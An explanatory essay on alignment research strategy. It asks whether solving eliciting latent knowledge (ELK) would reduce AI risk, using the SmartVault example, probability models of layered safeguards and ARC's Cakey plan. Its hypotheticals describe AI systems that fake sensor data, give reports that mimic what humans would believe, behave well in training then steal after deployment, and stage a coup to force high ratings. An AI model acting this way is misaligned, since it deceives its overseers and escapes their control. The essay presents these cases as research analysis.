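# Whether solving a narrowly stated subproblem would reduce AI risk

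## What a subproblem is and what it would mean for its solution to matter

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, even when the system is more capable than they are. Most researchers work on a subproblem, a smaller problem whose solution they expect to help with the whole. Many prefer a subproblem stated precisely enough that people can agree when a proposed solution fails. Stating a subproblem precisely does not establish that solving it would make AI systems safer. A much-discussed example is eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which the Alignment Research Center (ARC) put forward in 2021.

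### The SmartVault and the ELK problem

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) introduced the problem through the SmartVault, an imaginary building that protects a diamond. It has too many sensors and actuators for a person to operate well, so an AI operates them. The AI is built around a learned predictor, which takes the camera's current view and a possible sequence of actions and predicts the video the camera would show afterwards. People judge whether the predicted videos look good, a second model learns to imitate their judgments, and the AI searches for actions whose predicted video gets a high rating.

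A plan that stops the thief and a plan that fools the camera can produce the same video. In Scott Alexander's plain-language account, *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), the thief tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens and leaves with the real one. The people watching see a diamond and approve. But the predictor is unlikely to have forecast that video correctly unless its internal computation had registered the tampering. ELK is the problem of training the model to report such facts, which its computation registers but the video does not show.

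An obvious first attempt is to attach a second output, called the reporter, to the predictor's internal computation and train it to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can supply reliable answers only for situations they understand, such as when a weak AI tampers with the camera clumsily. If those answers contain no errors, two different reporters fit them equally well. The direct translator expresses the predictor's representation of the situation in human terms. The human simulator answers with what a person would believe after seeing the video. They agree on every easy case but give different answers when a plan is too subtle for people to follow, which is when the diamond's owner needs the truth. If the people labelling the data make even one mistake, the human simulator fits the data better because it reproduces the mistake.

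The formal version of the problem begins with an ordinary model M, trained to minimise a loss L (a measure of its error). A solution supplies a modified model M⁺ that does everything M does and can also answer a question Q in natural language, together with a training procedure that uses a similar amount of computation. Three conditions apply to the trained M⁺:

1. It runs in about the same time as M.
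2. When nobody asks it a question, its loss is close to that of M.
3. When somebody does, it gives an answer A that it does not unambiguously "know" to be worse than another answer A′.

Christiano and colleagues want a worst-case solution, one that works however training shapes the model. They restrict the questions to ones that people already understand and that have unambiguous answers, which they call narrow elicitation. They have no formal definition of "knowledge", so anyone who wants to show that a method fails must argue that the model understood the question, that its answer was plainly wrong, and that it had the right answer available, as when it correctly predicts the visible consequences of a theft while denying that the theft took place. People then have to judge whether the argument succeeds. ELK is therefore precise enough for people to agree about clear failures, but borderline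 cases remain open.

### Terms that recur

Ontology identification means finding which parts of an AI's model of the world correspond to the concepts humans use. The SmartVault's predictor might record what occupies each point in space, while its owner thinks in terms of "inside the vault" and "in the robber's bag", so a function is needed to translate the predictor's description into the owner's. Christiano and colleagues treat this as a special case of ELK, in which the AI reasons by inference in a probabilistic model and the correspondence with human concepts is unknown.

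Outer alignment is the task of choosing a training objective that would be safe for an AI to maximise, and inner alignment is the task of ensuring that the trained system pursues that objective rather than another that also scored well in training. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced both terms, and used "inner alignment" only for learned models that search for ways to achieve a goal. Its toy example is an agent rewarded for reaching doors in a maze where every door is red. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, the agent may go to the red objects instead. That would be an inner alignment failure, since it wouldn't result from a flaw in the reward. Rating the SmartVault's videos by how they look is, by contrast, an outer alignment failure, since an AI that maximised the rating would have reason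 to fake what the camera shows.

The streetlight effect is the tendency to search where searching is easy rather than where the answer is likely to be. The name comes from a joke about a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because the light is better there. Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues measured something like it in genetics in *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (2024). They found that diseases with early evidence of a promising genetic target were 16 percentage points less likely to yield breakthroughs than diseases where the early efforts had failed. Some people suspect that alignment researchers pick problems in the same way, as discussed later.

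### Why researchers want crisp statements

If a problem is stated precisely enough, a researcher can reject a bad idea on paper, without training a model. Christiano and colleagues test ideas with a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" describes a situation where it would fail. In one round, the builder suggests that a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the other people watching, and then label what really happened. A reporter that imitates an onlooker would then get some answers wrong. The breaker responds by describing a better imitator, which makes the best inferences possible using human concepts. The proposal fails because this reporter would pass the training by catching every trick a human operator could devise, but would miss an attack that corrupts the camera's memory through physics no human understands.

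Outsiders can also work on a narrowly stated subproblem. ARC ran an open competition for ELK proposals, with prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 each. In the first round of awards, it evaluated 30 distinct proposals from 25 people and awarded eight of those people a total of $70,000. People outside ARC could understand what it was asking for, and ARC could tell them where their proposals failed, although winning a prize did not mean solving the problem.

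The third attraction is that progress becomes visible. Paul Christiano, in *low stakes alignment*, argues that people who work on alignment as a whole tend to abandon every idea because none handles everything at once. Someone who solves a good subproblem has made progress, and someone who gets stuck on it is at least stuck on something easier. He does not think "inner" and "outer" alignment are good subproblems. He thinks they help intuition, but the boundary between them is too blurred for research. A person who assumes that models generalise correctly once the objective is good may have assumed away a central difficulty. In *My research methodology* he says cryptography began with similar vagueness. Its early practitioners told stories about how an eavesdropper might learn something about a secret, and only gradually turned them into exact definitions of security.

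That precedent is encouraging because it shows that a field can begin with informal failure stories and end with definitions, but it can't show that alignment's current definitions are the right ones. Christiano and colleagues report that many machine learning researchers distrust theoretical work on alignment because the feedback is poor and the connection to real risks is tenuous. A precisely stated problem does much to address the complaint about feedback. The complaint about relevance needs a different sort of argument, which must start by defining "relevant".

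### Four ways in which a solution could matter

People who say a subproblem matters may mean that solving it is necessary for safety, sufficient for safety, sufficient if other problems are also solved, or merely helpful. The SmartVault provides an example of each.

The claim of necessity is that no vault of this kind can be safe unless somebody solves ELK. If the AI makes plans that people cannot follow and does not report what it knows about them, the owner cannot tell a protected diamond from a stolen one. Christiano and colleagues say that people must avoid this danger in reality, but they name two ways to try without solving ELK. The owner could install more cameras, some of them watching the others, or could refuse to use an AI that selects incomprehensible plans. The claim of necessity depends partly on such alternatives failing. Christiano and colleagues distrust the first because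 a sophisticated enough plan might defeat any set of sensors, and the second because somebody may deploy the incomprehensible planner anyway if it works well.

Within the story, it is persuasive that solving ELK would be enough to keep the diamond safe. If the evaluators can ask whether the video shows what is really happening in the room and get a true answer, they can reject every plan that involves tampering without understanding how the tampering works. But the story has only one hazard. Christiano and colleagues make a weaker claim about the world at large, that there is "a good chance" that narrow elicitation would suffice for deploying powerful AI safely. Their reason is that people who remain safe can leave the harder questions about what they want to their wiser future selves.

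Solving a subproblem may be sufficient only if other problems are solved too. Suppose the owner uses the reporter's honest answers to score plans, then trains a new AI on the scores. The new AI might behave perfectly throughout training and steal the diamond once it is installed. Honest answers alone might therefore not protect the diamond, but they would if combined with a solution to inner alignment. Most serious claims about ELK depend on other solutions in this way, including ARC's own plan for turning a solution into a safe training objective.

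Finally, a reporter might reveal tampering with the camera but miss a forged diamond. Such a reporter would be useful to the owner, like an extra sensor, but the owner would still have reason to worry. Even an unsuccessful search for a solution could help in this modest way if engineers learned from it which failures to test for.

Different evidence counts against the claim that solving ELK is necessary and the claim that it is sufficient. Finding another way to protect the diamond would show that ELK isn't necessary, but it wouldn't show whether ELK is sufficient. If an honest reporter can coexist with a treacherous controller, then solving ELK is not sufficient on its own, though it may still be necessary. A necessary solution can also be worth nothing by itself, if the diamond disappears anyway because some other part is missing.

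### The form of a sufficiency claim

Claims that a solution would suffice, alone or with help, have a common form. Let S stand for "the subproblem is solved" and B₁ to Bₙ for the bridging assumptions, the further conditions that must hold for the solution to reduce risk in the world. The claim is then

S and B₁ and B₂ and … and Bₙ ⟹ risk falls.

The work of assessing it lies mostly in the B's. Four of them turn up nearly everywhere.

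For a subproblem's solution to matter, the formal statement has to match the real problem. A method could meet all three ELK conditions and still disappoint if people lacked the concepts to ask about the facts they most needed. Somebody also has to solve the remaining problems, which in the example above means inner alignment.

The method must also be affordable. In *My research methodology*, Christiano says a theoretical argument may show that an aligned system costs only a bounded amount more than an unaligned one. It still matters a great deal whether it costs 1.01 or 101 times as much, and only experiments can settle that. He expects the practical work that follows a good idea on paper to exceed the theoretical work by orders of magnitude.

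Developers also have to use the method. ARC distrusts voluntary restraint because a developer might deploy a dangerous planner because it performs well, and such a developer may also skip a safety method that makes the planner perform worse.

Researchers can sometimes turn a bridging assumption into a requirement of the subproblem, which makes the subproblem harder but leaves less to assume once it is solved. ELK does this by limiting computation and running time. Without those limits, AI assistants might solve the problem by slowly teaching people everything the predictor knows, using many times the predictor's resources. The limits rule out that method if it needs far more resources than the predictor.

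Christiano's *low stakes alignment* is rare in writing out most of the chain. He calls a situation low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so that developers can collect new data and retrain before anything irreversible happens. He claims that a good training objective is enough in such a situation. Let U_t(y) be the expected utility if the AI outputs y at step t and behaves in an aligned way ever after. Let ρ be the most that any single output can change that utility, and k the number of steps before retraining catches up. The goal is for the AI's total utility over T decisions to fall short of an aligned model's by at most a constant multiple of ρk√T. A hundred times as many decisions would raise this bound only tenfold.

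The argument for k = 1 is short. Write y_t for the AI's actual output and y\*_t for the aligned one. Acting as the AI did at step t and being aligned afterwards is the same thing as being aligned from step t+1 on, so U_t(y_t) = U_{t+1}(y\*_{t+1}). The total shortfall therefore breaks up into a sum of single-step shortfalls:

U_0(y\*_0) − U_T(y_T) = Σ_t [U_t(y\*_t) − U_t(y_t)].

If the training objective measures each of these utilities correctly, ordinary training works directly to shrink the sum, and a standard result in online learning theory bounds it at order √T.

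The standard result holds for convex losses, which have no false minima for training to settle in. Neural network losses are not convex, but Christiano offers heuristic reasons to expect similar behaviour and says that experiments could change his mind. Nobody can compute the utilities exactly, so he settles for doing as well as the aligned model in expectation. The strongest assumption is the low-stakes condition itself, which requires that no AI system anywhere can quickly corrupt its own training or take control of resources from people. This excludes many of the accidents that worry alignment researchers, because they are abrupt and irreversible. Christiano replies that plenty of danger remains even when the condition holds, because a world can also deteriorate through thousands of small changes that nobody understands.

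## Simple models of how much risk one solved part removes

The bridging assumptions behind a sufficiency claim may not hold, but assigning a probability to each one gives a rough idea of how much the solution would be worth. The probabilities in the examples below are invented, since nobody has measured the real ones. The examples still show that a solution's value depends heavily on whether the other parts of a system must also work or could substitute for it.

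### When every part must work

Suppose the SmartVault is safe only if its reporter tells the truth, its AI goes on pursuing the owner's goal after installation, and its owner asks the right questions. If these conditions are independent, so that meeting one does not change the odds of meeting another, the probability that the vault is safe is the product of their probabilities:

P(safe) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃.

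If the probabilities are 0.3 for the reporter, 0.5 for the AI's goal and 0.6 for the questions, the vault is safe with probability 0.09, the product of the three. A complete solution to ELK would raise the reporter's probability to 1 and the vault's to 0.30. That is a gain of 21 percentage points, but the vault would still be more likely to fail than not.

If the conditions on the AI's goal and the owner's questions are replaced with a single, much harder condition with a probability of 0.05, the same solution to ELK raises the probability of safety from 0.015 to 0.05, a gain of only 3.5 percentage points. Safety becomes 3.3 times as likely in both cases, so quoting only the multiple would make the two gains sound equal.

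*The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer 1993) builds an economic theory on this kind of product. The name refers to the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because one of them, the O-rings, malfunctioned. In Kremer's model, a firm must complete n tasks to make an item. A worker's skill, q, is the expected share of the item's full value that remains after that worker's task. Expected output is proportional to all the q's multiplied together. Kremer assumes that workers make mistakes independently and that a firm can't replace quality with quantity, so two mediocre chefs can't do the work of one good one.

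In such a model, small chances of failure compound quickly. If each of ten parts works with probability 0.9, all ten work only about 35% of the time. Kremer uses the same effect to explain how small differences in skill could produce very large differences in income between countries.

He also shows that improving one worker is worth more when the other workers are good, so firms whose other workers are all skilled bid the most for a skilled worker to fill the last job. A solution to ELK would likewise be worth most to a developer who had already dealt with everything else. In the vault, each extra percentage point of reliability in the reporter adds 0.3 points of safety when the other conditions have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, but only 0.05 points when safety depends on the much harder condition. Progress on inner alignment would therefore make a solution to ELK more valuable.

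Some of Kremer's assumptions, such as risk-neutral firms, fit AI safety badly. A q of 0.95 can describe a worker who ruins one item in twenty or one who always takes 5% off an item's value. Risk-neutral firms value these workers equally, but for someone guarding against an irreversible disaster, a 5% chance of losing everything is much worse than a certain 5% loss.

The assumption that the conditions are independent is also doubtful, because one insight into how models learn might help with all of them. In the extreme case, where the easier conditions always hold whenever a harder one does, the probability of safety equals that of the hardest condition, 0.3. Solving inner alignment alone would not change this probability, whereas under independence it would double the probability of safety from 0.09 to 0.18.

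### When repairing one fault does not help

In the series model, improving one part can reduce overall safety only if another part gets worse, which can happen because researchers and computing power are limited. Suppose that work on the reporter raises its probability of success from 0.3 to 0.6 but draws so many people away from inner alignment that the probability of success there drops from 0.5 to 0.2. The probability that the vault is safe then falls from 0.09 to 0.072.

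The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster studied a more general form of this difficulty in *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956). Wiens (2019), in *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think*, separates their mathematics from its economic setting. Somebody wants to maximise a goal F that depends on several quantities, x₁ to xₙ, while a constraint G = 0 limits which combinations are possible. Write Fᵢ and Gᵢ for the rates at which F and G change as xᵢ changes. At the best possible point, every quantity satisfies

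Fᵢ/Fₙ = Gᵢ/Gₙ.

The left side is the rate at which xᵢ can replace xₙ without changing F, and the right side is the rate at which the constraint allows the exchange. Suppose something forces one pair out of balance, so that F₁/Fₙ = k × G₁/Gₙ, where k is not 1. When F is maximised again under this restriction, each of the other equations gains a correction factor, which is generally not 1 either. The old balance between the remaining quantities is still attainable, but usually no longer optimal.

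*Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory* explains that if a system departs from the ideal in two or more ways, there is no guarantee that removing one departure will help, and adding another might even be better. For example, if a vault's AI wants the diamond for itself but plans badly, improving its planning brings the vault closer to the ideal in one respect but also makes the theft more likely to succeed. A partial solution might also do harm by encouraging developers to deploy a system sooner, as discussed later.

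Wiens points out that the theorem gives no reason for caution when F and G are separable, which roughly means that the trade-off between two quantities does not depend on the others. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz adds that the result has little bearing on whether people should generally try to get close to an ideal. The theorem does not show that partial progress on alignment is useless, but a researcher who claims that a partial repair will help has to explain how the repaired part interacts with the parts that are still broken.

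### When any one safeguard can prevent the harm

The owner might manage without an honest reporter if something else would catch the thief. Suppose the thief gets the diamond only if the reporter fails to expose the plan, the extra cameras miss it, and a guard who visits the vault notices nothing. Let these safeguards fail independently, with probabilities of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4. Then

P(harm) = 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.14.

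Cutting the reporter's failure rate to 0.1 lowers the probability of harm from 0.14 to 0.02, which removes six-sevenths of the risk. The improvement has this effect even though the reporter isn't necessary, since the cameras or the guard could save the diamond without it.

Safety engineers call this arrangement defence in depth. In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg apply it to the survival of humanity. Their three layers are preventing a catastrophe, responding before it becomes global, and being resilient enough that some people survive and rebuild. Multiplying the layers' failure rates gives the total risk even when the layers are not independent, as long as each rate is measured among the cases that got past the earlier layers. *Defense in depth*, a short reference entry, points out that halving the risk at any layer therefore halves the total.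 In the vault, halving either the reporter's or the guard's failure rate reduces harm to 0.07. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that it is usually best to invest substantially in every layer.

A good safeguard is worth most when the others are bad, the reverse of what happens in Kremer's firms. If the cameras and the guard each failed 90% of the time, the better reporter would cut the probability of harm from about 0.57 to 0.08. If they each failed 10% of the time, it would cut it from 0.007 to 0.001. Poor progress elsewhere is therefore a reason to invest in ELK for someone who thinks safeguards work as layers, but a reason to hold off on investing heavily for someone who thinks safety needs every part to work.

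The layered model is this encouraging only if the safeguards fail for different reasons. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares one safety technique that fails 1% of the time with ten that each fail 10% of the time. If the ten fail independently, all of them fail in one in ten billion cases. If they always fail together, the risk remains 10%, which is worse than the single technique's 1%.

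The vault can show what happens between these extremes. Suppose there is a 0.1 probability that its AI is deceptive in a way that defeats the reporter, the cameras and the guard together. Otherwise they fail independently, at rates that leave their overall failure rates at 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4. The probability of harm is then

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.667 × 0.444 × 0.333 ≈ 0.19.

If researchers cut the reporter's failure rate to 0.1, but the reporter still fails whenever the AI is deceptive, harm falls only to 0.10. The gain shrinks from 12 percentage points to 9, and the remaining harm is five times what it would be if the failures were independent.

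A different reporter could reduce harm slightly more even though it fails far more often. Suppose researchers made it work whenever the AI was deceptive but improved nothing else. Its overall failure rate would drop only from 0.7 to 0.6, but harm would fall from 0.19 to 0.09. This is why Dung and Mai say that researchers should often prefer techniques that fail in unusual circumstances to techniques that fail less often.

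They suspect that current techniques share many weaknesses. They considered, by argument rather than experiments, seven techniques and seven conditions that might defeat them. The cheap techniques, which train a model on feedback from humans, other AIs or a weaker supervisor, shared almost all their weaknesses. Six of the seven techniques would be at risk of failing if models generalised from alignment training in dangerous ways. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) had already warned that safety methods with uncorrelated failures may be hard to find, because many of the problems with training on human ratings also affect other methods.

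A reporter trained only on questions that people can answer would also depend on generalisation, so it might well fail in the same circumstances. This helps explain why ARC insists on a worst-case solution, which could still work when the easier techniques had all failed. In the layered model, a solution that does this removes the most risk.

### From a solution on paper to a reduction in risk

The gains so far assume that researchers have a solution, that it works in a real system and that somebody uses it. They also give the researchers credit for a solution that others might have found anyway. A simple correction is to multiply:

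expected reduction in risk = gain × P(transfer) × P(adoption) × P(nobody else would have solved it).

Transfer means that the formal solution works in real systems, and the probability of adoption assumes that it does. With illustrative values of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.5, the gain of 0.21 from the first vault becomes

0.21 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.0315,

or about three percentage points. The same discounts reduce the gain of 0.035 to about 0.005, and the gain of 0.12 from independent safeguards to 0.018. These are values for a solution already in hand. A project with a one-in-ten chance of finding the solution is worth a tenth as much.

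These discounts apply even to a mathematical proof of safety. Dung and Mai observe that a formal definition of safety may be too narrow to exclude every catastrophe, and that a provably safe system may perform too poorly for anyone to use it.

Adoption is particularly hard to reduce to one number. If 60% of developers use a method, it may remove much less than 60% of the risk, since one careless developer could cause a disaster. If adoption is already included among the parts that must work, discounting for it here would count it twice. The last factor is also crude. If somebody else would have solved the problem two years later, the original researchers deserve credit for two years of protection, which may be worth a great deal or almost nothing.

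### What X-risk analysis asks of a project

Researchers rarely put numbers into such formulas, but some use the same ingredients. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, offer a method for judging whether a project reduces existential risk, the risk of permanently curtailing humanity's potential. They write

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability,

although their multiplication signs mean only that the factors interact. Alignment research reduces the hazard, monitoring reduces people's exposure to it, and robustness research makes systems less vulnerable.

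Hendrycks and Mazeika advise researchers to choose problems by importance, neglectedness and tractability. Importance is the amount of risk that substantial progress would remove, similar to the gain in the formula above. Neglectedness helps researchers judge whether someone else would have solved the problem, and tractability whether extra work would make progress. They count measurable benchmarks as a sign of tractability. Stating a problem precisely may therefore raise its tractability score, but is not evidence that the problem is important.

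Hendrycks and Mazeika's X-Risk Sheet is a questionnaire with fifteen items. Researchers explain how their work should reduce existential risk, which hazards it affects directly, which contributing factors it affects indirectly, and in what future situation it could prevent a sudden, large loss of life. They also tick boxes if the findings rest on strong theoretical assumptions, if the approach depends heavily on human reliability, or if it sacrifices economic usefulness. Most of the remaining questions are about whether the work improves safety more than it improves general capabilities. These would reveal the problem in the vault example, where the AI became a better thief. Hendrycks and Mazeika give truthfulness as an example of the overlap between safety and capabilities, because researchers can make a model more truthful just by making it more accurate, which also makes it more capable.

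One of their completed sheets covers adversarial training, in which researchers train an image classifier on images altered to fool it. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that a powerful AI with a flawed objective would look for flaws much as an attacker does, so the technique might eventually help to protect objectives. But they concede that the mathematical measure of how far an image has changed may not be relevant to objectives, which lowers the probability that the technique would transfer. They also say that most real-world image classifiers don't use the technique because it reduces accuracy and lengthens training, which lowers the probability of adoption. They don't estimate either probability.

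Hendrycks and Mazeika do not want every project to have to prove a direct link to a particular failure, because they think accidents also depend on safety culture, competition and the cost of safety features, which a simple chain of causes leaves out. This is a fair criticism of the formulas above. If a failed attempt at ELK taught engineers to test their models better, none of the factors would include that benefit. But people can claim such indirect benefits for almost any project, so they are a weak reason for choosing one subproblem over another.

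### Necessity and value

Real safety arrangements usually combine both models. An honest reporter protects the diamond only if the owner acts on its answers. If the reporter is honest with probability 0.5 and the owner acts with probability 0.6, they prevent the theft 30% of the time, which gives the failure rate of 0.7 used earlier. With independent cameras and guards, a perfectly honest reporter would reduce the probability of harm from 0.14 to 0.08. Reducing it to 0.02 would also require the owner to act on the reports 90% of the time.

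Whether a subproblem is necessary therefore does not determine how much solving it would reduce risk. Even if safety is impossible without ELK, solving ELK is worth little alone when safety also depends on a condition with a probability of 0.05. Solving it can be worth a great deal without being necessary, for example when the only alternatives are unreliable cameras and an inattentive guard. To estimate its value in the real problem, researchers would have to establish what else safety requires and how well the alternatives would work.

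## The argument that solving ELK would yield a safe training objective

ARC's case for ELK rests largely on what researchers could build with a solution. Christiano and colleagues believe they could combine a worst-case solution with other techniques to make a reward signal that people would be happy for an AI to maximise, and so solve outer alignment. They offer the plan as a rough sketch that they expect to revise, and they leave most of the details to appendices.

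### The Cakey plan

The sketch starts from a deliberately silly example in which the most efficient way to train a very intelligent AI is to reward it for baking delicious cakes. The AI, Cakey, gets a score from 1 to 10 for each cake. Once it is clever enough, Cakey stages a coup and sets up a surveillance state that forces everyone to rate its cakes 10 for the rest of time. Cakes stand in for any goal that people judge by its consequences, and Christiano and colleagues think the sketched plan would work for the others too.

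They hope to obtain the skills and knowledge that Cakey would have acquired without ever training an AI to maximise cake scores. The plan has four steps:

1. Search for instructions that would let people with AI assistants bake cakes as good as Cakey's.
2. Use ELK to connect the model of the world inside those instructions to things people care about, such as whether somebody is alive.
3. Have the assisted people use this connection to score predicted futures.
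4. Train a reward model to reproduce their scores, and use it to train a new AI, "Hopefully-Aligned-Cakey".

The search for instructions combines two techniques. In imitative generalisation, a computer searches for instructions that would make a person good at a task, instead of training a model to do the task directly. Amplification gives that person a team of AI assistants so they can carry out instructions too long for one person.

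People could use a model of the world as good as Cakey's without anyone training Cakey, because the search has to find one. If baking the best cakes requires a detailed simulation of heat and batter, the best instructions will include one. The plan assumes that such instructions exist for everything Cakey could do, that the search takes about as much compute as training Cakey would, and that the assistants are trustworthy.

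The best instructions may also be opaque. Christiano and colleagues imagine an instruction that amounts to "Run this physics simulation, it's great". Someone who followed it would get excellent cakes but could not tell what else the simulation predicted. They would be in the position of the SmartVault's owner, watching a video in which everyone seems to be enjoying the cake. A solution to ELK would let them ask whether the people in the video are really there and unharmed.

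Christiano and colleagues expect problems at every step of the plan. After looking at many of the more obvious hard cases, they judged that ELK "contains much of the difficulty of the entire plan". They had no experiment or proof to support this judgement. If scoring the futures were nearly as hard as ELK, solving ELK alone would be worth much less.

### Why narrow questions might be enough

The people scoring the futures want to know how good each one is, but narrow elicitation can't establish this because the question has no unambiguous answer. Christiano and colleagues think narrower facts may be enough, because while the world is going well, it is obvious whether people are alive, healthy and happy. If that becomes unclear, something has already gone wrong, and the scorers can reject that future without deciding how to describe it.

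The scorers most need to know why a predicted video shows happy people. The ordinary explanation is that the AI met people's needs, they went on with their lives, and a working camera recorded them. But the same video could come from a false data feed, a camera pointed at a moving picture, a cast of actors, or people whose neurons are controlled by tiny computers. In all these cases, the result looks normal only because someone worked to make it look that way. The reporter has to distinguish the ordinary explanation from the alternatives, but it doesn't have to explain them. It could report that something beyond human understanding had happened, and the scorers would know to reject the plan.

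Asking for an explanation helps with questions that otherwise have no clear answer. Suppose the AI represents the world as constantly changing physical fields, and a woman asks it whether her chair is the one she sat on a minute ago. It should say yes if nothing has happened to the chair, because that is her explanation of why it looks the same. If somebody secretly swapped the chair for a replica, or replaced it one tiny piece at a time, philosophers could argue about whether it was still the same chair, but her explanation would be plainly false. The reporter also doesn't have to settle whether the ship of Theseus is the same ship after its crew replace its parts over many years, as long as it can say that the ship looks the same because the crew chose similar parts.

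Christiano and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a strawberry. If someone asks an AI to make a strawberry from scratch, there may be no fact about whether the resulting pattern of atoms counts as one. But the AI can report whether the object grew on a plant, whether that plant grew from the seed of another, and so on back to a plant that existed before the AI did anything unusual. They hope people can similarly check that their own future selves developed normally.

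Two further cases show what narrow elicitation would leave out. In the first, Alice asks Bob for a random number between 1 and 10, and he says 7 because tiny machines in his brain have influenced a neuron. Alice has no explanation for such choices beyond randomness, so Christiano and colleagues accept "randomness" as the reporter's answer. In the second, she asks him for the capital of France, and a machine makes him say "Paris". The reporter must not say that he learned it at school. Narrow elicitation would therefore reveal a machine that supplies Bob's answer to a factual question, but not one that influences his random choices.

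In the other case, people believe that miasma, or bad air, causes flu. The reporter need not teach them about viruses. If ten people fall ill with flu after a party, it should say that miasma was present, since that is the closest concept they have to what happened. It should not say this if a terrorist poisoned the guests. Even with a perfectly honest reporter, the scorers are therefore only as safe as their existing concepts allow.

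Optimism about ELK should bring some optimism about outer alignment, but only as far as somebody can build a safe goal out of answers to narrow questions. A shorter route to a safe objective would be to train a predictor so good that it must contain a model of what people want, elicit that model, and use it as the new AI's goal. The more questions ELK could get honest answers to, the closer developers would be to doing this. But even a defender of this reasoning has to concede that eliciting "human values" as a whole is implausible, because they are so complex and their boundaries are so unclear. A good predictor might not even contain a model of them if people act on passing rules of thumb and have no stable values to find.

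### When an honest reporter gives the wrong answer

The plan also assumes that an honest reporter's answers will be true when it matters. Adam Shimi, who developed the argument with Alex Flint, John Wentworth and Rob Miles, questions this in *Is ELK enough?* (2022) with a simple test of whether a solution to ELK would always tell the owner where the diamond is. Shimi describes two kinds of action plan for which the direct translator might get this wrong, even though the diamond's position is unambiguous and the action plan contains all the information needed to work it out.

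In the Matrix case, the plan permanently feeds every sensor the data it would have recorded if the AI had done nothing. The real diamond's position then makes no difference to what the camera shows, so an efficient predictor might stop tracking it and reuse its representation of the real diamond for the simulated one. If a thief then took the real diamond, the direct translator's answer would still be that the diamond was in the vault, because it would be translating faithfully from a model that now represented only the simulated diamond.

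The owner could ask whether anyone had tampered with the sensors. The predictor must have represented the tampering, because it can stop tracking the real diamond without risking wrong predictions only if the sensors are fooled permanently.

That question also fails in the Child AI case, where the plan creates a second AI that is smarter than the predictor. The predictor can't predict what this child will do, but it can predict that the camera will keep showing an undisturbed diamond, just as someone playing chess against Magnus Carlsen can predict losing without knowing his moves. It might then stop tracking events after the child's creation, including any tampering. The owner would have to ask whether the plan creates an AI that could tamper with the sensors. Shimi fears that there are many more cases like this, and that the owner would need to know all the right questions in advance. He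 doesn't claim that predictors that stop tracking events in this way are likely, but they are efficient and accurate, so a worst-case method has to handle them.

These two cases challenge the claim that solving ELK would be enough for safety. They are not failures of ELK as ARC defines it, because a predictor that has lost track of the diamond has no latent knowledge of its location to elicit.

In the discussion below Shimi's post, a reader replied that an AI that doesn't know about the theft can't plan it either. Shimi answered that the planner that chooses the AI's actions might be separate from the predictor and know things that the predictor does not. The reader had imagined a network in which the planner, predictor and reporter share most of their computation, which would give the reporter access to what the planner knows. Shimi accepted that his examples would not apply to such a network,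 and concluded that he had found a difficulty for developers who can't look inside the planner. The reader agreed that a separate planner would be dangerous, because it knows why it chose its actions, while a predictor that sees only the actions may never work this out. Plagiarism is similarly easy to commit but hard to detect from the finished essay.

Shimi objected that ARC had never said that access to the planner was needed. In the SmartVault story, the planner can be a brute-force search, which contains no knowledge to elicit. But Christiano and colleagues note in a footnote that a more realistic planner would contain learned models, and that ELK would matter for each of them. The argument therefore requires a solution that works on every learned part of a system.

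ARC's emphasis on explanations may also help with the regress of questions. In both of Shimi's cases, the camera shows a diamond for some reason other than a diamond in front of it, and the predictor must have used that reason to forecast the video. An owner who asked whether the camera shows a diamond because one is there might not have to think of every possible trick. This would work only if a lazy predictor kept enough of its reasoning for the reporter to find.

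### From daily judgements to a utility function

Even if the reporter answers every narrow question correctly, somebody has to turn the answers into scores. Some scores depend on concepts that nobody has yet, such as those needed to decide whether an alien form of life matters morally. ARC's solution is a form of indirect normativity, which defines an AI's goal through a process people could use to work out what they want, instead of stating it directly.

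The process begins with judgements that people can already make. With the reporter's help, a woman can learn what would happen to her over the next 24 hours under each action the AI might take. She can then say which resulting version of herself she would prefer to put in charge of later decisions. If tomorrow's version has eaten when the AI locks the door but has missed a meal when it doesn't, she will probably choose the one who has eaten, without needing to work out the long-term consequences of a locked door. She can also choose somebody else, for instance if she is about to die or thinks another person would decide more wisely.

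Call this woman H₀, and let u(h, p) be how much person h would like to delegate to person p, given the reporter's answers about what has happened to p. In a world without chance, Christiano and colleagues propose in effect that

Hₜ₊₁ = the person p for whom u(Hₜ, p) is highest,

where p can be anyone in any of the futures that the AI is considering. H₀ chooses H₁, H₁ chooses H₂, and so on. Since H₁ exists only in a possible future, nobody can ask her whom she prefers, so the AI predicts her answer. After many rounds the chain reaches a delegate, H_limit, who has had time to become wiser and to form opinions about matters that H₀ could not understand. The AI then chooses the action that it predicts H_limit would like best. In a fuller version, each delegate would also help to score the futures along the way.

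Chance complicates this, because each delegate has to choose a probability distribution over successors, and somebody must decide how to combine those successors' preferences. The AI must also answer conditional questions, such as what a person would say next week if the AI did one thing now and another later. Christiano and colleagues are unsure whether this is a reasonable demand, but they think it might be, because any AI that plans far ahead has to consider such possibilities at least implicitly.

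One objection is that no AI could predict the opinions of people in the distant future. Christiano and colleagues reply that it would hardly need to. Whatever H_limit wants, she will be unhappy if people have lost all power to achieve it. The AI can therefore keep people safe, gain influence on their behalf, and wait for them to decide how to use it. An unaligned AI would have to reason similarly about gathering resources for future copies of itself, which would do the same for later copies. Christiano and colleagues expect an aligned AI to manage this kind of reasoning if it is as smart as the unaligned one, reasonably good at understanding people, and honest about the futures it predicts.

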